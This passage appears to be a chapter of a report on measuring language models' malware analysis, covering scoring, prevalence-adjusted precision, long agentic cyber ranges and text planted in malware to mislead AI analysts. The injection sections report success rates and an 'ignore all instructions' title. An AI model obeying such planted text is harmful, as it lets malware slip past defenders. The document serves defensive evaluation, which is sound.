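The Android study by Zheng and colleagues shows that a correct verdict can be a poor measure of a model's analysis. Seven models first summarized each app's functions from the decompiled code. They then had to use those summaries to find the evidence, say what the app did, and decide whether it was malicious and, if so, of what type.

Zheng and colleagues took the right answers from 62 reports by security companies' analysts. GPT-5 converted the reports into a standard form, and four researchers then corrected 28 errors. Each piece of evidence consists of an action, the thing it affects and a target, such as stealing call logs and sending them to the attacker's server. The action counts for 0.6 of a match, the thing affected for 0.3 and the target for 0.1. A model needs 0.8 for credit, so it must get both the action and the thing affected right.

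The table gives results for four of the models. The evidence, behaviour and type columns are F1 scores, shown as percentages.

| Model | Malware recognised | Benign apps cleared | Evidence | Behaviour | Malware type |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 48% | 24% | 67% | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90% | 88% | 30% | 60% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 60% | 27% | 61% | 25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 36% | 19% | 55% | 8% |

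GPT-4o mini did as well as the others at recognising malware, but it also called most of the benign apps malicious and rarely identified the type of malware. There were so few benign apps that each one changes the score by at least four percentage points. Small differences in the benign-app column are therefore not meaningful, though the difference between Gemini and Claude is probably real.

The type matters because defenders need to respond differently to an infection that steals banking passwords than to one that shows unwanted adverts. Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek gave the wrong type for 74–87% of the banking malware and for nearly all the rootkits, which gain deep control of a device. They usually called both "trojans", a much vaguer category.

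Zheng and colleagues also read 350 of the models' reports to find where the reasoning first went wrong. In 34% of the failures, the model missed the decisive evidence. In another 24%, it found the evidence but did not connect it into an attack, and in 36% it identified the behaviour correctly but chose the wrong type. One model treated an app with a fake Instagram login page as harmless because the app also used legitimate advertising and notification software.

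The evidence scores probably understate the models' ability somewhat. Many apps share one report about their family, so a model may get no credit for a correct finding about a particular variant. Also, 41 of the malicious apps were packed and were never run during the analysis, so the input may have lacked the decisive code. The models date from 2025 or earlier and worked without tools. Current agents may do much better, but showing this would require a test that grades the same intermediate steps.

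### Whether real samples settle the matter

Synthetic results still matter to people who have access to real malware, because scores on real files can also be inaccurate. A score can be too high if the files are famous or easy to decompile, or too low if they come from a queue of cases that every other tool failed to solve. Wrong labels can shift it in either direction. None of the tests in this section gave a model both synthetic and real files under the same conditions, so none measures how much scores differ between the two.

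A tester can measure the gap between synthetic and real results by running one model version, with the same scaffold, task and time limit, on synthetic and real files of similar type, size and protection. Suppose the model correctly labels 48 of 60 synthetic packed programs and 33 of 60 real ones, each from a different family. The gap is 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 41.

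Six wrong labels among the 60 real files could make the gap much smaller but would not remove it. The model's true number of correct answers would lie between 27 and 39, or 45–65%, compared with 80% on synthetic files. Contamination would make the real files easier, so the gap would probably be wider without it. If the real files came from a queue of unsolved cases, however, the comparison would be invalid, because the synthetic programs were not selected in the same way.

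## Adjusting for how common malware and each threat are

Even a test on real, well-labelled files rarely contains malware in the proportion an analyst sees. Testers tend to use about as many malicious files as benign ones, because a test with one malicious file in a hundred would need thousands of files just to measure recall. They also decide how many files contain the trick they are studying. Anyone using the scores therefore has to work out how often an alarm would be right where malware is rarer, and separately how often the trick occurs.

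### How precision depends on prevalence

Take N files, of which a share p is malicious. A model with recall r flags r × p × N malicious files. With a false-positive rate f, it also flags f × (1 − p) × N benign ones. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = r × p ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

The invented classifier from the first section, with 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, had a precision of 82% when 10% of the files were malicious. At a prevalence of 1%, its precision would be 29%. Its recall and false-positive rate would be the same, but there would be 99 benign files for each malicious one instead of nine, so there would be more false alarms for each correct detection.

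People who see only the 2% tend to expect that most alarms will be right. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calculates its effect on software that monitors computers for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting ten records, which gives a prevalence of 0.002%. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one benign record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms would be right. Lowering its recall to 70% would reduce that only to 58%. But if it raised a false alarm on one benign record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be right, even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that such a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

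Axelsson acknowledged that his frequencies were assumptions and called for real measurements. He also had doubts about the largest test of the time, which ran detectors on simulated network traffic. The detectors caught far fewer unfamiliar attacks, but their false alarms did not increase. He suspected that this was because the testers had varied the attacks but left the harmless background traffic much the same. Testers who write synthetic malware can easily make the same mistake by putting most of their effort into the malicious programs and little into the benign ones, which determine f.

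The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the share of cases that have a property divided by the share that don't:

odds that an alarm is right = (r ÷ f) × odds that a file is malicious

At 1% prevalence, there are 99 benign files for every malicious one, so recall must be 99 times the false-positive rate for half the alarms to be correct. A model with 80% recall would have to flag no more than 0.8% of benign files.

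### Recalculating Project Ire's precision

The formula also works backwards, which is how a reader can tell that roughly half of each Project Ire test set was malicious. For the hard files, which its other tools had left unresolved, Microsoft reported a precision of 0.89, a recall of 0.26 and a false-positive rate of 4%:

odds that a file is malicious = (0.89 ÷ 0.11) × (0.04 ÷ 0.26) ≈ 1.24

Odds of 1.24 correspond to a prevalence of about 55%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true prevalence could be from about 50% to 60%. The driver test's figures give 54%. Microsoft also reported that the agent classified 90% of the drivers correctly, which gives 53% by a separate calculation, so the published figures are at least consistent with each other.

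The table shows how precision would change with prevalence if the agent's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same. All the figures are calculated, though the top row matches Microsoft's reported precision.

| Share of files that are malicious | Precision, using the hard-file rates | Precision, using the driver rates |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 55% | 89% | 98% |
| 37% | 79% | 96% |
| 10% | 42% | 82% |
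| 1% | 6% | 30% |
| 0.28% | 2% | 10% |

Because the rates are rounded, precision at 1% prevalence could be anywhere from 5% to 7% at the hard-file rates and from 25% to 36% at the driver rates. In a stream of 10,000 files with 100 malicious ones, the agent would catch 26 and raise 396 false alarms at the hard-file rates, and catch 83 and raise 198 false alarms at the driver rates.

The reported 0.89 is right for the queue that Microsoft tested. A company that puts a similar agent behind its own filters may also get a queue with plenty of malware, but one that runs the agent on every incoming file should expect a figure much closer to those in the lower rows.

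Benign verdicts, by contrast, are more often right when malware is rarer. They were right about half the time in the hard queue, but would be right 99.2% of the time at 1% prevalence. That is hardly better than the 99% from labeling every file benign without reading it, and the agent would still miss 74 of every 100 malicious files.

With the hard-file rates and 1% prevalence, reducing false positives would raise precision more than improving recall would. Perfect recall would raise precision from 6% to 20%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 4% to 0.4% would raise it to 40% with recall unchanged.

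### Where to get a figure for prevalence

The 1% prevalence is only an example, and the share of malware varies widely between real streams of files. In *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal*, van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues (2022) compared two streams over the same month in late 2021. VirusTotal received reports on 39.8 million files, and at least four antivirus engines flagged 14.8 million of them. A large security vendor's customers had 686.5 million files on their devices, and the vendor's antivirus product raised alerts on 1.9 million. Dividing these counts puts malware at about 37% of the files on VirusTotal and 0.28% of those on customers' devices.

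These shares are in two rows of the Project Ire table, and at the hard-file rates they give a precision of 79% and 2%. Someone who assumed that malware is as common on office computers as in a random month of VirusTotal files would expect most alarms to be right, when almost all would be false. The true share on the devices was somewhat higher than 0.28%, because the count includes only malware that the vendor's product recognised. But one reason VirusTotal has so much malware, according to van Liebergen and colleagues, is that people use it to share suspicious files and may deliberately hold back harmless ones that contain private data.

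Prevalence can also differ between parts of one stream. In *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, Li, Roundy and colleagues (2017) studied programs that appeared on only one computer and found 80 benign files for each malicious one, a prevalence of 1.2%. Attackers create unique files by altering each copy of their malware to avoid detection, but the prevalence was low partly because ordinary development tools also generate unique files.

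Li and colleagues' classifier caught 92% of the malicious files at a false-positive rate of 1.4%. At the full ratio of 80 harmless files to each malicious one, the formula gives a precision of only 45%. They first removed the most obviously harmless files, which raises the share of malware among those that remain. This often takes less work than improving the classifier, provided that the filter discards little malware.

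*The Company You Keep* (2013) tried to identify infected Android phones from the other apps on them. In one experiment, about 0.28% of the phones were infected, and only 14 of the 1,022 phones it flagged were among them. That precision of 1.4% was still almost five times better than picking phones at random. Such a weak signal can't justify wiping someone's phone, but it can help decide which phones to check first.

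A tester who doesn't know how common malware is in the target setting can publish a small table like the one above. The tester should at least specify whether the percentages are of distinct files, file arrivals, or infected devices, because the same malware can make up a different share of each.

### When the model's own rates change

The recalculation, like reweighting a score by file type, assumes that the model's error rates stay the same in the new stream, but they often change.

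Medical tests have the same problem. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, a test developed on hospital patients with a suspected disease will typically miss more cases but raise fewer false alarms when general practitioners use it for screening. In the article's simulations, both rates vary by as much as 30% depending on the population tested.

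Project Ire's false-positive rate would probably fall in the same way on everyday files. Every other tool had failed to classify the benign files in the hard queue, and ordinary office software should be less confusing. Unlike in the medical pattern, recall would probably rise, because everyday malware includes the easy cases. If the agent had a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a recall of 83% on everyday files, its precision at 1% prevalence would be 68%. The 6% in the table therefore shows that a precision figure from one stream may not hold on another, but it is a poor forecast of the agent's precision on everyday files.

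The labels on benign files need particular care because f matters so much when malware is rare. If half of the agent's false alarms on the hard files were really malware that the experts had missed, its false-positive rate would fall to about 2%, and its precision at 1% prevalence would double to 12%.

*When "Benign" Is Unverified* (Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case from memory forensics, the examination of a copy of a computer's working memory. In one public collection, a sign of injected code appeared in 53% of the records labelled benign. If 1% of computers were infected, fewer than 2% of the alarms based on this sign would be correct, even if it appeared on every infected computer. But nobody had verified that the computers labelled benign were clean. Some of the 53% might be infections, and others might come from security products, which also inject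 code into other programs. A tester cannot calculate a trustworthy precision from such a collection at any prevalence.

Testing on too few benign files also leaves precision uncertain. If a model raises two false alarms on 100 benign files, its false-positive rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 7%. At 83% recall and 1% prevalence, precision could then be anywhere from 11% to 78%. With 200 false alarms on 10,000 independent benign files, the range shrinks to 27–33%. A test meant for a stream with little malware should therefore contain far more benign files than malicious ones. Benign files are usually easier to collect, though checking that they are clean takes substantial work.

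### How many alarms the analysts get

Whether low precision is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. In a stream of 50,000 files a day with 1% malware, a 2% false-positive rate means 990 false alarms every day. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends describing false positives this way to show readers the workload. It favours precision and recall for detecting rare events, but warns that they can mislead if sampling has inflated the share of malicious cases.

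Even researchers who know that malicious activity is rare can underestimate how many false alarms a detector will raise. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a model for spotting attackers who misuse the legitimate tools already on a computer. When the researchers ran it on a live stream of commands from many customers, it produced far more false alarms than they had expected, which they traced to how rare malicious commands were. Tuning the model to raise fewer alarms would have risked missing more attacks.

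Language models can limit the harm from uncertain verdicts by escalating a program instead of calling it benign or malicious. In *TRIAGE-CPG* (Sava, Küchler and colleagues, 2026), eight models inspected a small part of each decompiled Windows program and then cleared it, flagged it as malicious or escalated it for deeper analysis. Half of the 600 test programs were malicious. The best model flagged 65% of the malware, escalated another 12% and cleared 94% of the benign programs. If analysts received every program it did not clear, 93% of their queue in this test would be malware. If only 1% of programs were malicious, the same rates would give a queue that was 11% malware.

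That could still be a reasonable trade. Sava and colleagues point out that analysts can correct an unnecessary escalation but may never review malware that a model clears, because it leaves the queue. Precision of 11% is tolerable if the next step is an automated sandbox run, but not if it is to block the file on every customer's computer.

To rank the models, Sava and colleagues average the share of malware not cleared and the share of benign programs cleared. This average, a form of balanced accuracy, does not change with prevalence, so it allows a fair comparison on a half-malicious test. But it weights the two error rates as if malware and benign programs were equally common. The best model scored 0.855. A hypothetical model that cleared only 9% of the malware but sent 20% of benign programs to the analysts would get the same score. At 1% prevalence, though, malware would make up only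 4% of the programs it sent them, compared with 11% for the best model, so the two underlying rates are more useful to a reader than their average.

### How often the tested threat occurs

Some tests study one particular threat, such as text inside a malicious file that tries to mislead an AI analyst. Their main result is a success rate among files that contain the text. In Santos-Grueiro's RARE-Bench, for example, such content succeeded in 35 of 40 cases in one setting and in none of 32 in another. Neither figure says anything about how many files in the world contain such text. To estimate the harm, a tester has to multiply three shares:

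share of malicious files misjudged because of the text = share that contain the text × share of those whose text reaches the model × share of those in which it changes the verdict

Suppose one malicious file in 10,000 contains such text, the text always reaches the model, and it changes the verdict in 35% of cases. The model would then misjudge 35 malicious files in a million because of it. In practice, the text may not always reach the model, because a tool may cut it or another product may block the file first.

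A synthetic test usually contains far more affected files than that. If a model recognises 80% of malware without the text and 52% with it, recall will be 66% in a test that adds the text to half the malicious files. With one affected file in 10,000, recall would be practically 80%. Readers need separate results for files with and without the text, as they do for packed and unprotected files.

The best recent count of such files comes from Cisco Talos, a security research group. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 distinct samples from four malware families, which Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, so the average across all techniques must be lower. As in RARE-Bench, one would also have to subtract the mistakes models make on clean versions.

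Dividing the 84 by the number of files VirusTotal received would not give a reliable rate, because the two counts come from different processes and nobody searched all the files by hand. VirusTotal received about a million new files a day in late 2021. At that pace, it would receive some 580 million over the 19 months, and the rate would be one in seven million.

Talos found its samples by searching for them. In *Introducing CAIRN*, Fetterman describes a toolkit with up to 24 filters that search a file's readable text, its behaviour in a sandbox and its antivirus labels. One filter looks for text addressed to AI systems. Fetterman argues that such text is always detectable because it must be plain text. This is a good argument for checking what a model is about to read, but a weaker one for searching stored data, because the search could miss unfamiliar wording or text that appears only after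 the program unpacks itself. The 84 samples therefore prove that the threat exists and give a minimum number of cases, but not a rate.

### AI-linked malware on customers' computers

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, checked whether 405 malware samples linked to AI in some way were in live use. Its report, *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), says that between December 2024 and June 2025, only 12 of them, or 3%, appeared on computers running the company's endpoint protection.

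Unit 42 and Talos counted different categories. Unit 42 included malware that a language model had helped to write, malware that used a model while running, and cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the file name. A sample could qualify without containing any text meant for an AI analyst, so multiplying Unit 42's 3% by Talos's 35% does not give a rate of successful deception.

The 3% is the share of known AI-linked samples that reached these customers. It could be mistaken for the share of malware reaching customers that is linked to AI, which a defender would like to know. To calculate that, Unit 42 would have to divide the number of AI-linked samples that reached these customers by all the malware on the same computers in the same months.

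Unit 42 concludes that about 97% of the samples exist only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal, and many of them look like research projects or tests of security products. But data from one vendor's customers can't establish this, because most malware never appears in any one vendor's data. Van Liebergen and colleagues found that only 1.2% to 1.8% of malicious files from VirusTotal also appeared on their vendor's customers' devices over a year, depending on how many engines had to flag a file. The remaining 3% in Unit 42's data is not low by comparison. The comparison is rough, since the vendors, years and selection methods differ, but it removes much of the reason to think that AI-linked malware is unusually unlikely to reach victims.

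The figure is also out of date, because the observation period ended 14 months before Unit 42 published its report. It excludes any sample that first appeared after June 2025.

A count of distinct files doesn't show that some threats spread much more widely than others. Seven of the 12 samples were variants of one ransomware program, FunkSec, while a single fake recipe app appeared in more than 50 organisations. Van Liebergen and colleagues found even larger differences in their data. The virus Virlock accounted for 7.9 million distinct files on VirusTotal but turned up on only about 3,300 devices belonging to the vendor's customers. An unwanted program called Dotsetupio turned up on 1.1 million devices, but it accounted for only 198 of the distinct files found both on VirusTotal and in the vendor's data.

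### Estimating a rate properly

To estimate a usable rate, a tester needs a *sampling frame*, the complete list of cases to draw from, such as every distinct malicious file that a company's filters caught in March. The frame defines the rate's denominator, so readers can see what the result covers. A collection of interesting samples from blog posts and search results has no frame, however large it is.

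Next, someone has to check how good the search is, because it can include false cases and miss real ones. Sophos, another security company, monitors customers' systems for attacks, and between July 2025 and June 2026 its staff tagged 86 cases as involving AI. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reports that when researchers reviewed them, only 34 were genuine attacks involving AI. In 25 cases, harmless AI tools for programmers had set off an alarm, and in the other 27 an AI-related keyword appeared only by chance. Analysts also knew of four genuine cases that the tag had missed.

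The tag thus had a precision of 40%, and it caught at most 34 of 38 genuine cases. The true recall may be lower, because nobody could count the cases that both the tag and the analysts missed. Thirty of the 38 cases involved fake AI software, again a different threat from text aimed at an AI analyst. The 38 cases also don't give a rate without the total number of attacks Sophos handled that year.

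A tester can estimate what a search misses by also checking a random sample of the files it did not select. Suppose the frame contains 100,000 malicious files and a text search selects 60, of which reviewers confirm 24. The reviewers then read the extracted text of 3,000 random files from the rest and find nothing. By the formula for zero counts in the section on synthetic samples, up to 0.1% of the remaining files, or about 100, could still contain such text. The total is therefore between 24 and about 124. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unselected files, and adding search terms would not show how many cases remain.

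If two teams search the same frame, they can also compare their lists to estimate how many such files there are in total. Suppose one team finds 80 files, the other finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. Because the first team found 20 of the second team's 40 files, we can estimate that it found half of all such files, so there are about 160. This method, which ecologists use to count animals, assumes that the teams search independently. If security teams read the same reports and search for the same phrases, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

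Estimates of how common a threat is also need a rule for counting repeated uploads. In late 2021, VirusTotal produced about 1.7 million reports a day on 1.5 million distinct files, of which 1.0 million were new to it. Unit 42 found that companies testing their own defences upload the same AI-linked sample several times within a short period, often during office hours. Counting every upload would make the threat look more common whenever many testers use the same well-known sample. Removing exact duplicates reduces this distortion, but estimates of workload should include them if a team must examine every file it receives.

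Even a careful estimate goes out of date, because attackers choose what to put in their files. Over the 15 months after the oldest sample in the Talos collection reached VirusTotal, Fetterman found the same text, copied word for word, in nine more scripts by at least four other attackers. None was a variant of the original program. Copying a few lines takes almost no effort, so the rate could rise quickly if attackers came to believe the text worked. It could also fall if defenders learned to treat the text as evidence of bad intent. A company that relies on such a rate should measure it again every few months, using the same frame and the same rule for counting.

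### Why a rare threat can still be worth testing

It makes sense to devote fewer resources to a rare threat. Suppose a company's model examines a million malicious files a year and misses 17% of them, or 170,000 files. If one file in 100,000 contained text aimed at the model and 35% of those succeeded, the text would cause three or four misses a year. A team that wanted to catch more malware next month should work on the 170,000 misses.

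The argument is weaker against an attacker who can choose where to use the trick. A rate across all malware treats the affected files as randomly scattered, but one attacker may add the text to every file sent to one company. For that company, the relevant figure is the trick's success rate on files that contain it, and a few missed files could matter more than thousands of missed adware programs. Interest in the method also extends beyond the families that Talos counted. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a code comment that can disrupt AI-assisted malware analysis.

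Defenders' use of AI also affects how common the threat becomes. Text aimed at an AI analyst is pointless where no AI reads the file, so its rarity in 2025 partly reflects how few attackers thought it worth trying. As more companies let models decide which files to block, attackers gain more from misleading those models. If testers wait until such files are common, companies will already rely on the models being tested.

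A synthetic test can measure an attack's success rate before the attack spreads, and can show whether a defence lowers it. RARE-Bench did this by comparing two ways of presenting the same file in the prompt. That comparison doesn't require an estimate of how common the attack is, but deciding how useful the defence would be does. For example, if an attack succeeds in 35% of the malicious files that contain its text, a defence that halves that rate prevents fewer than two misjudgements per million malicious files when one in 100,000 contains the text, and 1,750 when one in 100 does.

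## Moving from single answers to long, tool-using tasks

When we measure recall, precision and prevalence, we treat a model's work as one answer per file. An agent investigating a break-in may take hundreds of actions before it answers, and each action affects what it can do next. Scores on short tasks can therefore overstate or understate how well such an agent will do.

### What changes when a model acts

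CyberSOCEval gave models a log that already contained the answer. An agent has to gather the evidence itself, deciding which function to decompile, whether to run the file and when to stop looking. If it never opens the function that contacts the attacker's server, it can't report that server, however well it reads code.

Mistakes also carry over to later steps in a long task, whereas in a quiz each would lose only one mark. If an agent wrongly notes early on that a web address belongs to an update service, it will probably ignore later connections to that address, and its report may cite the note as if it were a finding.

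Tools can also fail. A decompiler may crash or produce wrong code, and an agent may take an empty sandbox report to mean the program did nothing. Tool output also accumulates in the model's context (its input) until the scaffold has to shorten or drop some of it, which may remove a detail the agent needs 50 actions later.

But an agent can also correct its mistakes. If it guesses a decryption key and the output is gibberish, it can try another, whereas a model that answers in one go gets no such feedback. The two-turn tool loop in RARE-Bench was too short to show much of either effect.

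### How errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, all of them must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before. Then:

chance of completing the task = pⁿ

The UK government test described below has 32 steps. A model that succeeds at 95% of steps would complete the whole task about 19% of the time, and one that succeeds at 98% would complete it about 52% of the time. A test of 100 questions could easily miss that three-point difference, even though it nearly triples the completion rate. To complete 90% of runs, a model would need to succeed at 99.7% of steps.

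Real agents rarely fit these assumptions. The table shows how changing some of the assumptions affects the 32-step task. All the rates are invented.

| Success rate on each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---:|
| 95% throughout | 19% |
| 98% throughout | 52% |
| 98% on the first 16 steps, 90% on the last 16 | 13% |
| 95% per attempt, and the agent notices half its failures and retries once | 43% |
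| 95% per attempt, and the agent notices all its failures and retries once | 92% |

The third row shows what might happen if wrong notes and a crowded context make later steps harder. A tester who measured 98% success on short tasks, each with correct starting information, would predict 52% success on the long task but observe 13%.

The last two rows show how much recovering from failures helps. If d is the share of failures that the agent detects, one retry raises the success rate of a step from p to p + (1 − p) × d × p. An agent that gets 95% of steps right on the first try and detects every failure does far better than one that gets 98% right and detects none.

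Even without retries, an average step success rate can give the wrong prediction for a whole task. Suppose an agent succeeds at 99.9% of steps on half the programs and 90.1% on the other half. The average is still 95%, but the agent completes 97% of the easy programs and 4% of the hard ones, or about half overall, which is more than the formula predicts. A single very hard step makes the prediction too high instead. With 31 steps at 99% and one at 10%, the average is about 96%, for which the formula predicts 29%, but the agent completes only 7% of runs. Testers can't reliably calculate the result of a long task from an average step rate, so they have to run the task.

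### The UK's cyber ranges

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models for the UK government, built cyber ranges for this purpose. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute's earlier capture-the-flag challenges mostly ran on Linux, in networks where every machine could reach every other. The challenges had few false leads and rarely included monitoring. According to Ghanem, exploring a large network is too boring to make a good puzzle, but it is where testers would learn the most about how models behave.

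"The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in from outside. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to The Decoder.

AISI reports the average number of steps completed per run and, separately, how many runs complete the whole attack. Every step counts equally, so an average of 16 steps does not mean that the model did half of the 20 hours of work.

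The table gives results for The Last Ones with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. They come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and from its joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026).

| Model | Published in 2026 | Average steps | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
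| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | not stated | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | not stated | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |

By July, the strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best results were six and seven complete attacks out of ten.

The averages don't show how much the runs vary. In April, much of Mythos Preview's lead came from its three complete runs, which contributed 96 of its roughly 220 steps. The other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6.

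Ten runs also leave a lot of uncertainty. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%, so the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on this cyber range could be chance. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed it before.

### How much the token budget matters

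In the simple formula, one failed step ends the run, so a larger token budget would make no difference. In AISI's tests, the average number of steps completed kept rising as the budget grew to the 100-million-token limit, and the institute expects it to rise further with more tokens. Some of that rise may come from agents recovering from failed attempts, and some from agents needing a long time to reach the later steps, but the averages don't show how much each contributes.

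Token budgets also affect results on shorter tasks. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks, which test one skill at a time, only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. Some needed as many as 50 million. AISI still uses a cap of 2.5 million for comparisons over time, though it knows this understates what models can do. With that cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

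Large token budgets needn't be very expensive, and building the range is harder than paying for the runs. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so ten runs would cost about $850.

### Zero Energy

In April, AISI warned that undefended ranges would soon be so easy that results on them wouldn't distinguish between the best models. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions.

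Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. The newer model's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one. Because both models succeeded in every run, their success rates don't show this improvement.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 independent runs on this range. With no failures, the formula for zero counts puts its true success rate there above 78%, with 95% confidence. These runs don't show how it would do on another hardened network.

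Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login credentials. The result is therefore better evidence of how well the models can move around inside a network than of how well they can break into one. AISI plans to test the two levels of initial access separately.

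### What the ranges leave out

AISI says The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders or defensive tooling and don't penalize actions that would set off an alert. CAISI adds that The Last Ones contains an attack path its builders planted deliberately. Zero Energy gives attackers fewer of these advantages because it has automated controls and no planted path, but it still has no security team watching and responding.

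The missing penalty may matter more than it seems to, because it lets an agent scan every machine and try hundreds of passwords without consequence. On a monitored network, each noisy action risks discovery. If each of 200 such actions had an independent 1% chance of alerting someone who would stop the attack, about 13% of runs would avoid being stopped. The agent that recovers best on an undefended range could therefore be the first one that defenders catch. Ghanem said that evading monitoring was probably the first thing he would want to check.

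Other parts of the setup make the models look weaker. AISI uses a fairly simple scaffold for its narrow tasks, limits tokens on both kinds of test, and does little to tune the setup for open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in but less to search. AISI describes the Zero Energy result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

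### When short tasks and ranges disagree

The measured gap between open-weight and closed models can depend heavily on the choice of test. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested, trailed closed models by four months on 70 narrow tasks and by nearly seven on the ranges. It matched Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on the narrow tasks and Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on The Last Ones.

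The difference between four and seven months is therefore the gap between the release dates of two consecutive Claude models. Lags measured this way jump from one release date to the next, so they look more precise than they are. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

A second open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, showed a similar pattern. It matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. Someone who saw only the narrow-task scores would have expected both open-weight models to do better on long attacks than they did.

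GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. According to AISI, step counts can't show whether a model that stalls lacks the skill for the next step or can't sustain a long plan. The two explanations lead to different predictions, because a model that lacks one skill might do well on another network that doesn't require it.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared an open-weight model from October with a closed one from June on three new ranges with stronger security. The two models performed about equally, and neither completed AISI's hardest range. AISI concludes that the gap between open-weight and closed models has broadly held, while open-weight models have become more capable.

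These tests show that models are rapidly getting better at carrying out long attacks. The results are only indirect evidence about malware analysis, where an agent has to explain what someone else's program did.

### Investigating an incident

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), by Wu, Velazco and colleagues, comes closer to a defender's work. The test uses logs from a controlled Microsoft cloud environment in which the researchers staged eight multi-step attacks. An agent answers 589 questions about the attacks by writing database queries to search 57 log tables.

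To make the questions, the researchers built graphs that link alerts to the accounts, machines and files involved. Each question starts from one point in a graph, and the answer is another point, so the agent may have to follow several links. The answers come from the graph, although a language model wrote the questions. An agent that gives a wrong final answer can still get partial credit for evidence it found along the way.

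The average score in the basic setup was 0.249 out of 1, and the best model scored 0.368. Because the scoring gives partial credit, the best model got fewer than 36.8% of the questions fully right. These results are for models from the first half of 2025 and are a poor guide to current ones. Microsoft reported a score above 0.5 for GPT-5 a few months later.

The agent has to find the relevant records itself, but it learns from the question that something happened and roughly where to start. An analyst often starts with an alert that turns out to be harmless, and has to decide when to stop investigating. A test without harmless incidents can't measure how often an agent reports an attack that didn't happen.

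### Where reverse-engineering agents get stuck

Reveree, the framework that Benkraouda and colleagues built around capture-the-flag challenges, assesses the steps leading to an answer as well as the answer. It divides a run into eight stages, from identifying the file type to producing the flag. Scripts check the four stages that leave a clear trace, such as building a solver (a program that computes the flag). A language model judges the four that require comprehension, such as recognising the main algorithm. This model isn't told whether the run succeeded and must quote evidence for any credit it gives.

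One of the researchers, an experienced reverse engineer, independently labelled 15 runs. The judge's decisions matched 53 of the expert's 60 on the comprehension stages and were stricter in six of the other seven.

The researchers ran nine Claude and GPT models in one scaffold. On NYU-CTF, the harder of their two collections, solved and unsolved runs reached these stages:

| Stage | Solved runs | Unsolved runs |
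|---|---:|---:|
| Understood the relevant control flow | 54% | 54% |
| Recognised the main algorithm | 76% | 46% |
| Worked out what a valid input must satisfy | 49% | 19% |
| Built a solver | 81% | 54% |

Successful and failed runs differ in how often the agent worked out the algorithm. Over half of the failed runs built a solver, but only 19% had worked out the conditions it needed to satisfy, so many agents apparently started writing code before they understood the problem. Part of the difference may come from the challenges, since those that agents fail probably have more obscure algorithms.

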